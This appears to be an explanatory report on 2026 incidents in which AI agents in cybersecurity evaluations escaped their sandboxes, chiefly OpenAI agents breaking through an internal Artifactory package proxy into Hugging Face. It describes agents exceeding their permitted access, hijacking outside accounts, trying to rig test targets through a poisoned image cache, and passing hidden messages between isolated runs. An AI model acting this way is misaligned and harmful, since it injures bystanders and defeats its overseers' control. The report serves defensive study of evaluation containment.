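# Attacks that start in AI test environments: isolation, outbound network control and audit trails

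## What is an agent test environment, and why can an attack start there?

An agent test environment is the set of computers, network connections and software in which a developer evaluates an AI agent or trains it on tasks. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by running commands and using tools, with little or no human input between steps. The task may be to repair a program or fill in a spreadsheet. In cybersecurity tests, the task is to break into a computer, because developers want to know how well a model can do that before they release it.

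In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in such a test had left their environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its own models had entered the systems of real organisations. In both companies' tests, the models had a working computer, plenty of time and an instruction to attack something. An attack can start in a test environment because the test deliberately provides these, and only the environment's boundaries and the model's own judgment keep the attack on its intended target.

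### One evaluation from start to finish

A program called the harness runs the test. It gives the model its task, passes the model's commands to tools and collects the results. The commands run in a separate, enclosed part of the environment called the sandbox. The AI Security Institute, a British government agency, describes this split in *Sandboxing*, a chapter in the manual for its evaluation software, Inspect. In Inspect, the harness handles the model's request to use a tool, while the shell command or Python code inside that request runs in the sandbox. The model normally runs outside both, on its developer's servers, and exchanges text with the harness over a network connection.

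One example is ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI was running in July. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common way of scoring.) *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on flaws in real software that the software's makers had already repaired: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The benchmark measures whether an agent can turn a known flaw into an attack that lets it run code with privileges it should not have.

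A run begins when the harness gives the agent the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The researchers withhold the fix by default to keep the conditions realistic. The agent works in a container, an enclosed set of processes that shares its host's operating-system kernel. The target runs separately, in a second container or, for kernel tasks, in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The target contains the flag, a piece of text that can't be reached by legitimate means. The agent reads code, sends an input, observes the result and tries again, and it can ask for a reset if it breaks the target. Each run has a two-hour limit, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 289 model calls per task.

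Scoring has two stages. The first compares the submitted text with the flag. In the second, another AI agent reads the complete record of the run and judges whether the first agent used the task's intended flaw or got the flag another way. This second stage lowers the scores considerably. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 through the intended flaw, and Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. In most of the other cases that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent had found a nearby flaw that was easier to use. More rarely, it decided that the given flaw was useless and looked for an entirely different way in. Agents in this kind of test therefore commonly depart from the route their testers intended, even when they stay inside the test environment.

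Security professionals call this kind of exercise a capture-the-flag task, and held competitions in it long before language models took part. Anthropic's version usually includes a story. For example, the model may be told that it is an employee of a made-up company and must break into another machine on the network to retrieve a flag. The task doesn't specify a method, so a program can score it immediately by checking the flag, which is a string of text. However, the score alone doesn't show how or where the agent got the flag.

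*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark with some of the same makers, stops a step earlier. It uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the code that contains it, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. To pass, the input must crash the version of the program from before the repair but not the version from after it. The agent has no flag to find and no system to break into. The targets in these tests are copies of software that other people run, so the work can have effects outside the benchmark even if the targets are isolated. Some of the agents' inputs also crashed current versions of the programs and, together with a wider search, led the researchers to 34 previously unknown flaws.

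### Why developers switch safeguards off

A commercial model reaches its customers behind several layers of protection, including classifiers, which are programs that screen the model's input and output and block work such as writing malware. If these layers stay on during a capability test, the score reflects the filters rather than the model's abilities. ExploitGym reports that with OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 was stopped before its first action in 88.2% of cases and never got past looking around in the rest. Developers want to know what the model can do without the filters. OpenAI explains in the technical report on its incident that it uses the result to design the safeguards the model will need on release.

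A model can keep its safety training when its other safeguards are switched off. The access programmes that the ExploitGym researchers used removed the filters but left the training alone, and GPT-5.4 still refused 36 of the tasks on safety grounds. Anthropic's models also still had their safety training when they broke into outside systems, but they lacked the outer layers of safeguards, which seem to matter a great deal. After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. With the harness and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial coding product, the tendency could fall to less than one percent of what the company saw with the bare instructions it uses for research models. These figures are preliminary and come from a company measuring its own product, but the effect is large enough that it would probably remain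 even if they were off by a fair amount.

Without those layers, the test environment has to provide the protection. Anthropic acknowledged this after its own incidents, writing that testing without release safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." A month later, it added in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

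Cybersecurity tests also put more strain on that layer than most other tests do. Anthropic notes that they favour persistence and inventiveness in getting round obstacles, and developers run them many thousands of times. The company's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. Anyone who read only a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly miss events that rare.

### What the agent holds, and who else is involved

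An agent needs privileges to do its task, and most of them are also useful for other things. The command line is the clearest example, because an agent can use it to compile a test program or to explore a network. OpenAI's research environment provided a shell, Python, a browser and the ability to install software packages, in combinations that varied with the task.

Package installation makes it hard to cut a sandbox off from the internet completely, because programs depend on other programs stored in public collections online. The ExploitGym researchers sent all outgoing traffic through a proxy with an allowlist, a list of the only destinations the agents could contact. It included the package collections for Ubuntu and Python, and the tools for building the browser engine. OpenAI used an internal package proxy, a service called Artifactory, which fetched and stored public packages so that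 the sandboxes did not have to. In both setups, the agent could contact a machine that had internet access.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to a computer system. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same Artifactory credential. Sharing a credential is convenient, but it also gives runs that should be isolated from each other a common place to read and write.

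Each agent gets modest computing power (four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory in ExploitGym), but the total can be large. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the ExploitGym experiments OpenAI began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. Agents can also work for many hours. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the runs in which its models attacked outside systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Developers have a reason to allow long runs, because a short limit understates what a model can do. When the ExploitGym researchers extended the limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept solving further tasks and showed no clear plateau.

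In 2025 guidance, the AI Security Institute classifies isolation by which tools the model may use, how well the host computer is protected from it, and what it can contact over the network. A shared credential for a permitted service doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, which may be part of why it is easy to overlook.

A single test usually involves several organisations. The examples below come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident reports and from the two benchmark papers.

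| Party | Part in the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and decides which safeguards to switch off | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Third-party evaluator | Builds or runs tests of a developer's model | Irregular, the company that supplied the environments in Anthropic's three cases |
| Compute provider | Rents out the computers on which a test or a related application runs | Modal, a cloud company where a customer hosted a CyberGym application |
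| Benchmark author | Writes the tasks and the scoring rules | The research teams behind ExploitGym and CyberGym |
| Bystander | Has no part in the test at all | A security company whose scanner installed a malicious package that an Anthropic model had published |

These parties can easily overlook duties that fall between them. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment gave them access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. ExploitGym warns that some of its tasks may be impossible, and not all of them have a known solution, so whoever runs the benchmark may have agents working on a problem that has no answer.

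### Two directions of threat

The older worry about organisations that test AI models is that someone will break into their systems. Thieves know that evaluators have access to unreleased models and confidential results. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described two such episodes. In March, an attacker found a web application that a researcher had put online with its login check silently disabled, took a key for public models from it and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, other attackers probed METR's public systems at length, apparently without reaching private data. METR distinguished these episodes from cases of agents hacking their way out of evaluations, which it had not found in its own work at that point.

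In the second kind of case, the system under test acts outward. Anthropic now lists both the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a model) and the possibility that its own models hack their way out among its risks. Strong logins and closed ports help keep out a thief, who starts outside with no access. An agent starts inside, with a command line and valid credentials from its testers, so the boundary has to control outbound traffic. A theft harms the evaluator and its partners, whereas an agent acting outside the test can harm people who have never heard of it. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge in the AI Security Institute's own testing, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model behind most of them internet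 access, so that model did not need to break out of isolation.

Anthropic says that a capable agent is a threat in itself, even where there is nothing sensitive for it to take. It says this has to change how people view test environments. If they consider only the first threat, a test range full of invented companies looks close to harmless, because it holds no customer records or trade secrets and can be replaced with a fresh copy if an agent wrecks it. Anthropic's own incidents support its position. The tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive systems or customer data, which protected Anthropic but not the three organisations that could be reached through an open internet connection.

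The relaxed view was easier to defend when models were poor at hacking. By March 2026, the AI Security Institute was warning that more advanced agents might find and exploit flaws in their sandboxes, and it had built a benchmark to measure whether they could. A small case of an agent using a gap in its environment had become public a year and a half earlier.

### A precedent from 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI's *o1 system card*, its report on tests of two new models, o1-preview and o1-mini, rated their cybersecurity risk as low. With twelve attempts at each task, the final o1-preview solved 43% of the high-school-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of the college-level ones and 7.3% of the professional ones. Each attempt allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use, which is few by the standards of 2026.

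In one attempt by a version of o1-preview that lacked the release candidates' additional safety training, a bug in OpenAI's infrastructure kept the target container from starting, which made the task impossible. The model searched the network for the target and found the host machine's container control service, which was reachable because of a misconfiguration. Through this service it found the broken container and briefly tried to repair it. It then used the service to start a new copy and got the flag from it, without exploiting the flaw that the task was about.

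OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting. It said that its security had not depended on the boundary between container and host or on that of the virtual machine, and that its infrastructure stayed secure. It also saw elements of instrumental convergence in the episode, meaning the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources. Both readings are fair. No outsider was harmed, and a system administrator in a hurry might have done the same. But a broken task and a supporting service open to the agent were enough for a weak model to bypass its exercise, and a supporting service was again the way out for OpenAI's far stronger models in 2026. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024), which covers the finished o1, reports that the company did not observe the same kind of shortcut on its cybersecurity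 tasks with that model.

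## How did OpenAI's test agents get out of a closed network?

In most of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, agents could not connect to the internet directly, but they could contact an internal service that had internet access. Between May and July 2026, agents used that service to exchange notes, reach the internet and finally take over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The main account of these events is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from 7 to 13 July themselves, but their assignment did not cover the earlier training runs or the events of 19 July, so descriptions of those rely on OpenAI's own account.

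### The environment before the incident

OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container and controlled network access separately, so an agent could have a full set of tools without an open connection to the outside. Some runs had no tools or internet access, while others had limited browsing or package installation. In the ExploitGym runs, at least, the containers sat inside virtual machines, which added another layer between the agent and the hardware.

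Two internal services supplied these containers with material from outside. The first was the package proxy, OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. OpenAI used it partly to reduce direct contact with the internet and partly to make installation more reliable. The second, WebCache, let some workloads read internet content under central rules. OpenAI wanted the two services to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, keep agents away from prohibited destinations and show which model had made each connection.

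OpenAI also meant most agents to work alone. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, says that the company let agents delegate work to one another in only a fraction of runs. Separate containers were supposed to keep the other runs apart.

The package proxy undercut both kinds of separation. It needed internet access to fetch packages, and every container that installed packages had to be able to contact it, often with a shared credential. Wijk and colleagues add that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to create entries in Artifactory's cache, and that, as they understand it, JFrog did not design the product to hide one user's activity from another. A caching proxy stores what its users request, so a request for something new leaves an entry that other users can see. At one point, agents put messages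 in the names of made-up discussion pages and requested those pages from an outside software-hosting service, and Artifactory stored the names.

A workload's transitive reach is everything it can affect through the services it is allowed to contact, including whatever those services can contact in turn. An agent in one of these containers could directly contact a few internal addresses. Its transitive reach included the other agents' containers and, if Artifactory had a suitable flaw, the internet.

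### Notes in the package store, May and June

The first file that OpenAI can confirm agents wrote to Artifactory dates from 20 April, but its account begins on 8 May, with a training run unrelated to hacking. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to documents on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. After reasoning at length, it tried to make Artifactory fetch them through server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request with the server's network access. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file in Artifactory along the way.

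Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that OpenAI's staff had forgotten to upload. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In its recorded reasoning, the agent said this was unlikely to work. From 13 May, other agents exploring Artifactory found such notes and began adding their own, so agents in runs that OpenAI wanted to keep separate were sharing messages through the package store.

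The agents did this without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI had given them the shared credential so that they could install packages, and it also allowed them to write. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes it as an upload credential "left behind", which makes it sound like an oversight that a routine clean-up would fix. OpenAI's account suggests a harder problem, because package installation depended on the credential.

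On 26 May, agents got server-side request forgery to work, partly by using information from the message board. This made Artifactory send requests to outside addresses for them and return the responses. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around the same time, but the runs continued.

WebCache failed the same evening, in an unrelated workload. Agents allowed to read web content through it found six Hugging Face user tokens that their owners had exposed publicly. They used the tokens to write to Hugging Face, then set up a small relay program on its hosting service. Within an hour of first writing to the platform, they sent a Google search through the relay. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode was connected to the July intrusion. It still matters for the design because the service OpenAI provided for controlled access to web content also let through requests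 that created things on someone else's website. Once the relay existed, limiting which sites WebCache could contact was no longer enough to limit which sites an agent could contact.

In June, the agents extended their use of Artifactory. They directed its requests to a public relay service on 4 June and to an interface that only Artifactory could reach on 12 June. The second request points to a wider problem, because a server usually trusts traffic from its own machine more than traffic from elsewhere. By 26 June, agents were posting the technique on the message board so that others did not have to rediscover it.

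In the meantime, OpenAI had started training a new model for persistence and for working with other agents. It did not intend to release this model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the dates from a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference in August, and places the start of training on 11 June. Both the notes and the route to the internet were available while the model trained, and it later drove most of the July activity.

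### Administrator rights and the first repair, 26 June to 6 July

Artifactory identifies its users by tokens, each with a digital signature that only Artifactory should be able to produce. On 26 June, an agent in an ExploitGym evaluation found that an old function for renewing tokens did not check the signature properly. The shared credential had made every agent a user without administrator rights, and this agent used it to obtain a valid token with administrator rights. JFrog lists a flaw that matches this description under improper verification of a cryptographic signature, and notes that any user without administrator rights could exploit it.

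Such a flaw can survive for years in well-tested software. *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026), an analysis by the IT company noze, points out that tests of a login system often try only valid signatures. The old function would pass all such tests. Only a test that checks whether the system rejects an invalid signature would expose the flaw.

Within 22 minutes of getting the token, agents had created two administrator accounts. They then installed plugins, scripts that extend Artifactory and run with its privileges, and by 29 June they were using them to execute commands. The agents now controlled the server between the sandboxes and the internet. They shared commands, results and credentials on the message board, which was on the same server.

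Early press reports disagreed on the date of this takeover. The Register, as noze notes, gave 26 June, while SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) put it between 4 and 6 July, when OpenAI discovered it. By then the agents had held administrator rights for eight days. OpenAI found out because the volume of agent activity made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. Responders who investigated the next day found an unknown administrator account, unauthorised repositories and the plugins.

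They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A newly built Artifactory server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable renewal function and limited the kinds of request agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog the same day. The new server started with an empty cache, so the message board disappeared, although the responders had not set out to remove it. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

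### Back on the internet, 8 and 9 July

The repair worked for less than two days. On 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server ended in errors. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent loaded a page from the public bug tracker of an open-source project. The earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined had started about three hours before.

The agents recreated the message board the same day. They could no longer use the shared credential, but the new server accepted some requests without a login, including requests to create a directory in its cache, so they wrote messages as directory names. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. A directory name holds little text, so the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands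 of entries.

On 9 July, an agent working on an ExploitGym task gained root access, meaning full control, on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A second agent independently did the same that night. OpenAI's report does not name the flaw that allowed this. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It then got out by exploiting some of Artifactory's functions.

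The refusal was one of the few times in the sequence that a control did what OpenAI wanted. The agent had broken out of the sandbox, but that gave it no power over the network rules. Other agents had reached the internet a day earlier without root access to the virtual machine, so breaking out of the sandbox was neither necessary nor enough to leave the network. A stronger sandbox would have protected the virtual machine but made little difference to internet access as long as the agents could still contact the same Artifactory.

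Artifactory was built to fetch packages, so it was an awkward way to use the internet. From the morning of 9 July, agents combined it with public web services that could make more flexible requests on their behalf. The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for the intrusion into Hugging Face.

### The poisoned image cache and the stolen key, 9 to 13 July

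Some agents tried to change the test they were taking. The target's container starts from an image, a packaged copy of the files and programs it needs. OpenAI's environment got these images through Artifactory. An agent that could replace the image with its own would control the target and could read the flag.

From 9 July, agents exploited a zero-day in how Artifactory cached images. They sent a request that Artifactory interpreted one way to determine where to store an image and another way to determine which image to fetch. Artifactory then fetched an image the agents had prepared and stored it under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, the older benchmark. Security engineers call this cache poisoning. JFrog says the flaw lets a logged-in user write outside the intended cache path, and rates its severity as medium. That rating may be fair for an ordinary company's package server,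 but in a test environment the flaw endangers the target and therefore the test result.

OpenAI confirmed that the agents had replaced the cached image but found no evidence that any workload loaded the replacement. It also acknowledged that a target container created or restarted at the right time could have run the replacement automatically. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had prepared easier versions of many targets and had looked for a way to force a reset, but never found one. This evidence suggests that the attack failed because no restart occurred. OpenAI does not describe any control that detected the substitution.

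On 13 July, agents took over Artifactory a second time, using a flaw called unsafe deserialization. A program with this flaw turns received data back into working objects before checking that the data is safe. The agents made a malicious software package, stored it in an outside account whose credentials had leaked, and had Artifactory fetch and process it. They could then run code inside Artifactory, and they stole the secret key it uses to sign tokens.

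Stealing the key gave the agents more durable access than they had in June, when they exploited a flaw that made Artifactory issue an administrator's token. OpenAI could end that earlier access by blocking the faulty function. With the key, the agents could forge valid tokens themselves. Deleting their accounts or fixing the deserialization flaw would not have stopped them, because Artifactory would keep accepting the forged tokens until OpenAI replaced the key. Half an hour after the theft, agents were using a forged token to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

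### Inside OpenAI's cluster, 19 July

The stolen key still worked after the run in which agents stole it. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents based on a different internal model searched parts of the Artifactory cache that anyone could read without a login. Earlier agents had left the key there in encrypted form, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The new agents used this material to regain administrator access, which did not require the first group to have kept a program running on the server. OpenAI says that the new agents' model came from the same family as Astra, its next model at the time, but had different post-training, the later stage of training in which a model acquires much of its behaviour.

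The same day, agents broke out of a container in which Artifactory was running. A container shares its host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can let a program inside the container take control of the whole machine. The agents noticed that the machine's Linux version had a flaw with a published exploit, downloaded the exploit and adapted it. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026), a warning to the university's staff, classifies the flaw as an out-of-bounds write, in which the kernel writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. A researcher had submitted a working demonstration on 4 July, 15 days earlier. OpenAI could have acted on the kernel flaw in advance, but it could not have patched the Artifactory zero-days, which were unknown to the maker until the agents found them.

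The machine belonged to a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that distributes containers over many computers. Programs in such a cluster have identities called service accounts. In the Black Hat talk that Willison transcribed, OpenAI's speakers said some of these accounts had more permissions than they needed. Agents used the accounts to become administrators of the cluster. They started a container with access to its host's files and, after one failed attempt, also attached a copy of a machine's disk.

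The agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud service for storing credentials. These included Artifactory's master keys and the credentials of sensors that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with the sensor credentials may be able to interfere with the system meant to detect it, although OpenAI does not report that the agents did so. By this stage, the agents could also alter the boundary of the network they were in. They created load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, and gave them public addresses. This may have exposed a limited part of the internal research environment to the internet.

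OpenAI's accounts differ on the order of these steps. In the talk, the kernel flaw came first, followed by the cluster permissions and stored secrets. In the technical report's timeline, agents read the secrets at 14:43 UTC and gained root access on the machine at 15:59. According to the timeline, the credentials used in the first step came from files on a worker machine that agents had already compromised, so the agents may have controlled more than one machine by then. If the timeline is right, a prompt kernel update on the machine it names would not have protected the secrets, and the excessive permissions and the credentials stored on working machines look like the more important failures.

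The agents were still working on their assignments. Around 17:00 they replaced the connections to a CyberGym target with ones they controlled, and at 17:34 they captured a flag with a memory-corruption exploit. OpenAI's staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs three minutes later.

### Why the July repair did not hold

The repair did close the route OpenAI designed it to close. On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous tokens from the rebuilt Artifactory that were valid for a year, but they failed to turn these into administrator rights. They became administrators again on 13 July, using a different zero-day. JFrog says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Even if that is accurate, the patches would not have covered the unknown flaws these agents were finding.

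After the repair, Artifactory still had internet access, the sandboxes could still contact it, and it still fetched things from outside at their request. A proxy like this is always at risk of server-side request forgery, because only its checks on the requested address stop it from making illegitimate fetches. Artifactory supports many package formats, and several had their own faulty checks. Between 27 July and 25 August, JFrog published six such flaws, including some in the handling of Terraform, Ansible and Cargo packages. OpenAI has not said which flaw the agents used on 8 July, but several were evidently available to them.

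Many flaws remained in Artifactory. JFrog's full list contains 20 published between December 2021 and January 2026, and 43 published in the five weeks from 27 July. Far more effort was going into finding flaws by then, so the increase doesn't mean that Artifactory is worse than similar products. noze reports that official records credit OpenAI researchers with eight of the nine flaws that JFrog fixed on 27 July. The newest flaw on the list let an attacker become an administrator without logging in. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that JFrog released a fix on 28 August and that attackers were publicly exploiting the flaw by 1 September. An operator who relied on fixing Artifactory's flaws one at a time would have been exposed again within weeks.

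The second weakness of the repair was that it removed the shared credential but left functions that needed no credential, so the agents could still write to a place that other agents could read. To close this message board, OpenAI would have had to stop one run from seeing what another had caused the server to store. Nobody seems to have tried this. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of the response did not know the board existed or did not grasp its significance. They were repairing a server after a break-in, and they restarted the evaluations with the same kind of agents, the same tasks and the same way of exchanging information.

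Sources disagree about how much of this OpenAI should have foreseen. The company says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, objects in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the environment was never designed for hostile code. He considers it plain bad design to have a shared, internet-connected component that every supposedly isolated agent could reach. He notes that browser makers have long assumed that attackers will break their sandboxes, so they build further layers to limit the damage. According to noze, the package proxy was "the entire perimeter" of OpenAI's environment.

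The evidence mostly supports Horatau on the architecture. The May message board required no exploit, and after that a single flaw in one product was enough to reach the internet. OpenAI concedes much of this in its technical report, writing that blocking direct internet access is insufficient if workloads can exploit shared services with other connections. But his title goes too far. A package proxy is a common and usually sensible way to keep machines off the internet, and this one was adequate as long as the programs behind it couldn't find new flaws in it. JFrog puts the computing behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, which few attackers would ever have devoted to an internal package server. OpenAI's mistake was to keep relying on the proxy as a boundary once its models could break it, and to do so again in July after seeing them succeed.

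The table lists the boundaries in OpenAI's environment, roughly from the agent outward.

| Boundary | Assumption behind it | How the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate container for each run | Agents in different containers cannot communicate | All of them could write to and read from the same package store |
| Virtual machine around the sandbox | An agent cannot gain control of the machine that contains its sandbox | Two agents independently gained root access on 9 July |
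| Ban on direct internet connections | An agent that cannot connect to the internet cannot use it | The ban stopped a direct attempt on 9 July, but Artifactory sent requests on the agents' behalf |
| WebCache | Central rules keep web access within approved limits | Agents sent write requests through it and built their own relay outside |
| Shared package credential | A login with few rights is safe in many hands | It gave separate runs a common place to write, and a faulty signature check turned it into administrator access |
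| Artifactory's login system | Only Artifactory can issue valid tokens | Agents stole the signing key through a deserialization flaw, and others found it in the cache six days later |
| Image cache | An image stored under a trusted name is the trusted image | A flaw in the cache let agents store their own image under that name |
| Rebuilt Artifactory of 6 July | Blocking the known flaw and removing the shared credential closes the route | Other flaws led to the internet, and agents could still write without a login |
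| Container around Artifactory | The host's kernel keeps the service confined | The kernel had a flaw that had been public for 15 days |
| Permissions inside the cluster | Control of one machine or service does not lead to the rest | Service accounts had excessive rights, and agents became cluster administrators and read 956 secrets |

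## How did the intrusion pass through outside cloud accounts into Hugging Face?

After the agents reached the internet on 8 July, they looked for material about their own tests. Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's datasets and solutions, and that same day they began asking each other for such material on the message board in OpenAI's package proxy. Between 9 and 13 July, they took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, stored files in a stranger's account at another company, and broke into the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users.

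### An application without a login

The Modal customer had put a web application for the CyberGym benchmark online without a login. Such an application has to run programs on whatever people submit. Modal says anyone on the internet could use the customer's sandboxes to run code, according to *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report.

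According to OpenAI, an agent posted a method for exploiting the application on the message board at 03:32 UTC on 9 July, along with a CyberGym API key. The key's role is unclear, because OpenAI also says the application required no authentication. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the agents' first recovered command with root access at 04:01, whereas OpenAI lists the first code execution at 08:30 and the first confirmed root access at 11:34. The earlier time is probably more accurate, because Hugging Face used logs recovered from the container. At first the agents could run only one command per submission, but by 20:16 two of them had a continuous command line with root access.

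The container was far more useful to the agents than Artifactory, which could only fetch things for them, because it could run their programs and had an ordinary internet connection. They used it to query other companies' services with leaked credentials, forward requests and publish results where other runs could find them. It also outlasted their short-lived sandboxes. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's observation that each test environment started from scratch, yet the agent rebuilt its tools, recovered its channels and continued.

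Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that the agent had exploited code written by the customer and had not compromised Modal's platform or its isolation. This is consistent with OpenAI's findings that the agents became root inside one customer's container, and OpenAI reports no further access to Modal's systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), an early article, is less careful. It reports that Hugging Face updated its account to make clear that Modal's infrastructure was intact, but also says that the agent accessed Modal's "systems". A flaw in the platform could have exposed every Modal customer, whereas the open application exposed only its owner and whoever the agents attacked from it.

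### A stranger's account and free web tools

OpenAI doesn't name the company it calls Organization 1, which stores software packages and container images for its users. On the evening of 9 July, agents found one user's credentials in a public archive of pasted text, and 45 minutes later they uploaded an image to that user's account. The credentials were valid, so the agents didn't need to exploit a flaw at the company. Until 13 July they used the account to store responses from other services, more credentials and malicious packages, including the one they used to take over Artifactory a second time. OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond this account.

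The intrusion involved more accounts than these two. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI, in a 28 July update, counted four accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident, plus a few that agents had accessed in other evaluations. The agents used one of the four as a relay and staging path and another for data storage. They only read from the other two and did not use them against Hugging Face. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services. If so, the update grouped different kinds of access together, because it introduced all four accounts as cases of exposed credentials and the Modal application needed no credentials.

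The agents also passed data through free public tools for pasting text, sharing files, inspecting web requests and taking screenshots of web pages. One agent used a screenshot service to query Hugging Face with a stolen token, then read the response from the image. The agents built a message format on top of these tools, with channels, sequence numbers to order the pieces and checksums to catch errors. OpenAI observed no compromise of the tools themselves. They worked as they do for any visitor, and their operators may have noticed nothing unusual.

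Leaked credentials also gave the agents their first access to Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the tokens on the message board. An agent in a training run had already used an exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May to look for a missing file, and the WebCache break-out later that month had also relied on such tokens.

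### From an uploaded dataset to a production machine

Hugging Face lets people view datasets in a browser, using programs called workers to open files that strangers have uploaded. The agents attacked the part of these workers that loads a dataset according to its configuration, and found two flaws in it.

One flaw involved a file format that lets a dataset refer to data stored elsewhere. The loader followed such references even when they pointed to files on the worker itself. At 04:38 on 11 July, a worker opened a dataset the agents had prepared and returned its own internal configuration, including credentials for Hugging Face's production environment. The credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. The other flaw was a template injection, in which a program treats outside text as instructions. An agent used it to run its first command on a worker at 16:07 the same day.

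Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes both flaws as ways to execute code. The company corrected this in a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. According to the summary reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the file-reference flaw only returned the contents of local files, and OpenAI likewise says that the agent had run no operating-system commands at that point. This would have made the intrusion harder to detect, because a monitor that watches for unfamiliar programs would have found nothing in the eleven and a half hours between the first stolen credentials and the first command.

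The agents then installed a small control program on the workers. Every five seconds it checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands, and it uploaded the results there. The workers were therefore exchanging data with their own company's website, which is harder to recognise as an attack than a connection to an unknown server. The agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

Using public datasets this way also exposed the stolen material to other people. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a threat-intelligence team, describes two public repositories the agents used for storage during the intrusion. The team's monitoring system catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files with their contents largely intact. The agents uploaded all of it in under nine hours, from the evening of 11 July into the next morning. They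 encrypted some of what they stored in public, such as a 16-megabyte private CyberGym archive, but evidently not all of it.

### From one worker to several clusters

A worker that only opens datasets should have little access to anything else, and Hugging Face had partly achieved this. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on one worker and obtained temporary credentials for the underlying machine. The agent could use them to read information about that machine and the worker's own container, but Hugging Face's access rules blocked its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

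An agent based on OpenAI's internal research model gained root access on a production machine. Shortly before midnight on 11 July, it used a worker's service account to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With this secret, it could list about 54 destinations. It also had administrator-level, read-only access to one cluster's inventory. Early on 12 July, agents created a container with access to its host's files in one connected cluster, and another container in a second. According to OpenAI, it took under 13 hours to get from the first command on a single worker to administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters. Measured from the first leaked file, it took about a day.

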